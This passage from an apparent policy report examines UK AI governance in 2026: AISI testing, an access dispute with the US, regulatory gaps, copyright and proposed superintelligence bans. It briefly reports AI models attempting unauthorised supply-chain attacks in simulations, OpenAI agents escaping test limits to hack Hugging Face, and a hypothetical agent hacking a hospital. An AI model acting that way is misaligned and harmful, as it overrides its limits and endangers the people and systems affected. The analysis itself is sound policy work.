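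Larger models persuaded people more, but extra training aimed at persuasion made a bigger difference, increasing the effect by up to 51%. The AI Security Institute noted that with this training, a small open model could rival a much larger one. Telling a model to pack its replies with facts and evidence worked better than other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiment is strong evidence that a conversation with a model can change opinions, but weaker evidence about elections, because researchers recruited the participants to hold these conversations and most voters may never seek out a political argument with a chatbot.

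Another AISI study surveyed nearly 2,500 voters about their ordinary use of chatbots. In the week before the 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics. In a related experiment, people who asked a chatbot about political issues learned about as much as those who searched the internet, and did not end up with more false beliefs. A chatbot instructed to persuade is therefore a greater concern than one answering questions, although AISI noted that other studies had found more misinformation.

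### The access dispute of 2026

All this work before release depends on companies' consent. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the American president on cyber security, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico that the office made the request "because they're American companies" and because it wanted to secure American systems first.

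Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to a group of American organisations. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to AISI. Some work at the institute continued, and on 28 September it published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

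On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the first press report of the request and the report of its withdrawal. AISI therefore probably went without early access for longer, at least to Anthropic's models.

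The American position was defensible, since a government might reasonably want to repair its own systems before a model that can attack them is shared abroad, even with an ally. But the delay removed the main advantage of testing before release, which is that the developer can still change the model or withhold it. The delay also exposed a weakness that a British law might not fully fix. Parliament could require companies to provide access, but an American company could then face conflicting orders from two governments, and the American government would have more power over it.

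Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access to models and do more to support British testing firms and develop common standards. The Inspect software is a good start, because other testers can use it whatever the US government decides. But ministers cannot learn from common standards what an unreleased model can do.

### The November letter and the search for better methods

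On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors sent Burnham a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which his office published the next day. They wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it if development continued on its current course, and that the consequences could be significant. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors judged that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times, they added that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

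Part of their case came from AISI's own measurements, which showed that the length of cyber task models could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. These figures support the claim about speed, but they do not establish that people will lose control, which also depends on how models behave and how well people supervise them. The House of Lords Library has noted that experts disagree about when, if ever, this will become a significant risk. The directors' uncertainty was therefore appropriate, and ministers should include it when they quote the warning.

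Better methods of control will have to come partly from outside AISI. Its Alignment Project funds research into making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and in February 2026 it announced grants to 60 projects, with £27 million in total funding from AISI and its partners. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state body that backs high-risk research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which set out to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do in a defined setting. In London, Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users or pursue hidden goals, while Conjecture, founded in 2022, has worked on systems whose reasoning people can follow and control. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI would stretch its technical staff by becoming a research funder, but it already funds research through the Alignment Project. The November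 letter strengthens the case for the grants, because more testing alone will not produce the safety techniques that AISI's directors found lacking.

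## Making rules: existing regulators and the missing law on frontier AI

AISI's directors can warn the prime minister about a dangerous model, but they cannot order its developer to do anything. Regulators can give orders, but Parliament created them for other purposes, such as protecting personal data or keeping markets competitive. Governments have relied on these regulators since March 2023, when Sunak's ministers published a white paper (a policy proposal, often issued before legislation) on regulating AI.

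### Five principles and no new regulator

The white paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision and obtain a remedy.

Ministers chose not to put the principles into law. They expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, but no such duty followed.

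The government had good reasons to start with existing regulators. They could begin without waiting for an Act of Parliament, and the medicines regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a new AI agency would. The same model may be harmless when people use it to plan a party but risky when they use it to sift job applications, so it made sense to regulate how it is used. Ministers also feared that heavy rules would drive young companies abroad.

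The Ada Lovelace Institute replied in 2023 that large parts of the economy had no regulator able to apply the principles properly. No single body supervises how employers recruit, for example, and oversight of policing is patchy. Sector regulators also usually encounter a general-purpose model only after a bank or hospital has started using it, when the developer has already determined most of what it can do.

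Existing regulators have considerable powers within their own areas. The data protection regulator can demand information about how a company uses personal data, order it to stop, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, can make social media and search services reduce the risk from illegal content, including content made with AI. The Financial Conduct Authority can hold banks and insurers responsible when the AI they use harms customers. The Competition and Markets Authority can investigate mergers between AI companies and set rules of conduct for the most powerful technology firms. None of these regulators approves general-purpose models before they go on sale.

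Two parliamentary inquiries examined this approach in 2024. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that bind them. Chi Onwurah raised the worry again in September 2026, when she wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, the author of Labour's AI growth plan. Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, the state research funder. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this a clear conflict of interest.

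According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons inquiry on the governance of AI found that some developers had not given AISI access to their models for testing before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* records that the MPs still thought regulating sector by sector was right. The two conclusions are compatible, because a sector regulator can supervise a bank's use of AI even if nobody has the power to inspect the underlying model.

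### The law Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Starmer's government committed itself to very little in the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for legislation. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*).

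Ministers worked on a bill and considered requiring developers to submit their largest models to AISI for testing. In early 2025 they postponed it, reportedly because they did not want to antagonise the new Trump administration. They then talked of a broader bill that might also cover copyright, and the work on compulsory testing lapsed. On 16 July 2026, four days before Starmer left office, a minister answered a question in the Lords about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill" and to AISI's research, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

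The delay has made the law harder to pass. In 2024 Parliament could have made the companies' recent promises legally binding. Since the access dispute of 2026, a British testing law would also risk conflict with the US government.

### The copyright fight

Copyright took up much of Parliament's attention. In December 2024 ministers proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, supported the idea, partly because developers could otherwise train their models in countries with looser rules. Many musicians, authors and publishers opposed it.

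Peers led by Baroness Kidron, a film director, tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make developers disclose which works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of this duty several times, but the Commons rejected each one. Peers gave way in June 2025, and the bill became law without the duty. It instead required ministers to publish a report and an economic assessment. In March 2026 ministers dropped their preference for the opt-out without choosing a replacement.

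The older law therefore still applies. A developer training a model in Britain generally needs to own the material or have a licence for it, but a breach is usually a civil matter, as the lawyer John Buyers explained in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). The law also has limited reach abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

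### An American model goes on sale in Britain

Suppose an American company trains a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, then sells access to it in Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety. They fall at different points in the life of this model:

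| Stage | Gaps the committee identified |
|---|---|
| Training and use inside the company | No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds; insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use |
| Before release | No statutory power to obtain access; no independent verification of safety claims; no required evidence of safety; insufficient safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed |
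| After release or an incident | No mandatory incident reporting; no power to restrict or halt a model; inadequate liability and redress; insufficient protection for whistleblowers |

A company does not have to tell any British body what it plans to build before it starts training a model. If its work falls under British data law, which can apply to foreign firms that serve people in Britain, the data protection regulator could ask about personal data, but not about whether the finished model might help someone attack a power station. Parliament has set no level of danger at which a developer must take extra precautions, and setting one would be difficult. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

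Once a model is ready, its developer can decline AISI's voluntary tests or ignore their results. If a British bank wants to use the model, the financial regulator can question the bank about its controls, but the bank may know little about how the model was trained or tested. These gaps would matter most for an open-weight release, which the developer could not undo.

Suppose the model, working as an agent, breaks into a British hospital's computers. The hospital would normally have to report a serious breach of patient data within 72 hours. The developer would have no general duty to report that its model was responsible, or that the model had done something similar in testing the month before. Police could investigate under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but its main hacking offence requires a person who intended to gain unauthorised access, and there might be no such person in this case.

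Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter that September, Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

No British authority could simply order the developer to suspend the model until it was safe. The data protection regulator could restrict its use of personal data, and Ofcom could act if the service fell under the Online Safety Act, but neither power is designed for a model that hacks hospitals. Patients might be able to sue. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has concluded that English law can make people and businesses liable for harm from AI even when they did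 not intend it. Lawsuits may eventually compensate some victims, but they do not give officials the facts during an attack.

An employee could be the first person to raise the alarm. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reports that former OpenAI and Anthropic staff told the committee in October that they had left over safety concerns. An engineer in California who raised the alarm would depend mainly on American law for protection.

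### A regulator, a rights law or a cyber bill

The committee that identified the ten gaps wants a regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to halt models. Keeping the two separate has a practical advantage, because companies may share models and research more readily with an institute that cannot punish them. The committee also favours a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It accepts that none of these measures would be enough alone.

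Geography limits all of the domestic measures. The committee noted that firms in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, develop most advanced models. A regulator could stop an American company from selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop the company from training one in California or recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It could still reduce British exposure to a model sold as an online service, and the threat of losing British customers might persuade a developer to hand over test results.

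The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, starts from harms that people already face, such as flawed profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. The committee of MPs and peers complained that powerful developers could pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator, with lighter duties for low-risk uses and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It would ban some uses, including inferring people's emotions, as well as very powerful systems that could escape human control, as Rijo reported.

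This plan deals much better with the job applicant or the prisoner than a law aimed only at frontier developers would. Its breadth is also its main weakness, because one bill would have to define an unacceptable use of biometric data, a high-risk workplace tool and an uncontrollable superintelligence, and a dispute over any of them could delay the rest. The committee would leave much of the detail to codes of practice, which are easier to update, but its bans would still need definitions clear enough for a court to apply.

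Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a more modest bill that would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and look for gaps between them, and would put principles similar to those of the white paper into law. He introduced it for a second time on 4 March 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025). Private member's bills like this one, which are brought by MPs or peers who are not ministers, rarely pass without government support. In June 2026 he was still telling the Lords that Britain needed a cross-sector law "now", in a debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026). The authority would help people who did not know which regulator to complain to, but it would do less about frontier AI because the bill was not designed around testing or halting models.

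### The bill to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, went much further on 8 September, introducing a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill. Its definition of superintelligence depends on whether a system could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. Sobel argued that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control.

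ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Deliberately pursuing automated AI research would carry the same penalties. Ministers would have to monitor large suppliers of computing power and prescribe precautions against improving AI's dangerous skills, such as hacking and manipulating people.

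The provisions on research would have the most immediate effect. No prosecutor could safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so the draft is meant to stop developers well before that point. But leading developers already use AI to help build their next models, and the draft covers AI systems that run experiments with "material autonomy". It could therefore criminalise some current work at Google DeepMind in London but not the same work in California. The draft also contains mistakes, including a penalty clause that refers to the wrong subsection.

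Supporters see the bill as a first step towards an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back it and to seek an agreement through the G20, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). ControlAI's general call for binding rules on the most powerful AI has wider support, from over 125 parliamentarians according to Sobel. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems, has also worked with MPs. The member who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two PauseAI staff or volunteers for their help (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

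The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. MPs probably did not debate it that day, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, used it to press for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

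### Why ministers prefer a narrower law

The government opposes Sobel's bill, and Narayan has given two practical reasons. He told an event at Labour's conference that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

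The copyright argument is weak. Buyers told Breese that Narayan was overstating English law, and a developer with enough licences could go ahead. The infrastructure argument is stronger for now, but the government is trying to attract the data centres whose absence Narayan cited. That argument also implies that Britain would lose little from a ban.

Ministers have a stronger objection to acting alone, which is that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. They rejected an emergency "kill switch" for this reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarised a BBC report. The objection holds for a model that people abroad can use to attack British systems, but less so for harm caused by British organisations relying on a faulty model, which a local suspension could stop.

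The UK public appears to want more law on AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK adults in late 2024 and asked what would make them more comfortable with AI. The most popular answer, chosen by 72%, was laws and regulations that prohibit certain uses and guide the use of all AI. The question did not mention superintelligence or the possibility of slower economic growth, so the answers show support for regulation in general but cannot settle the argument over Sobel's ban.

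The government's own route is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of organisations that provide essential services. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, ministers said they would explore strengthening the bill and the wider regime to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. They would also look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A September letter from Narayan (2026) had told the business committee that the full range of interventions remained under consideration.

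Using a bill already under way could be much quicker than starting a new one, and reports of near misses would help officials spot a dangerous pattern before it caused serious harm. But hospitals can report only what they see, so unless ministers extend the duties to developers, the company in the example could still keep quiet about a failed test, refuse AISI access and release its model. A narrow amendment could require developers selling frontier models in Britain to give AISI access before release and to report serious incidents quickly. Companies accepted the principle of testing at Bletchley, and Burnham is already asking other governments to support prompt incident reporting in his Manchester Compact.
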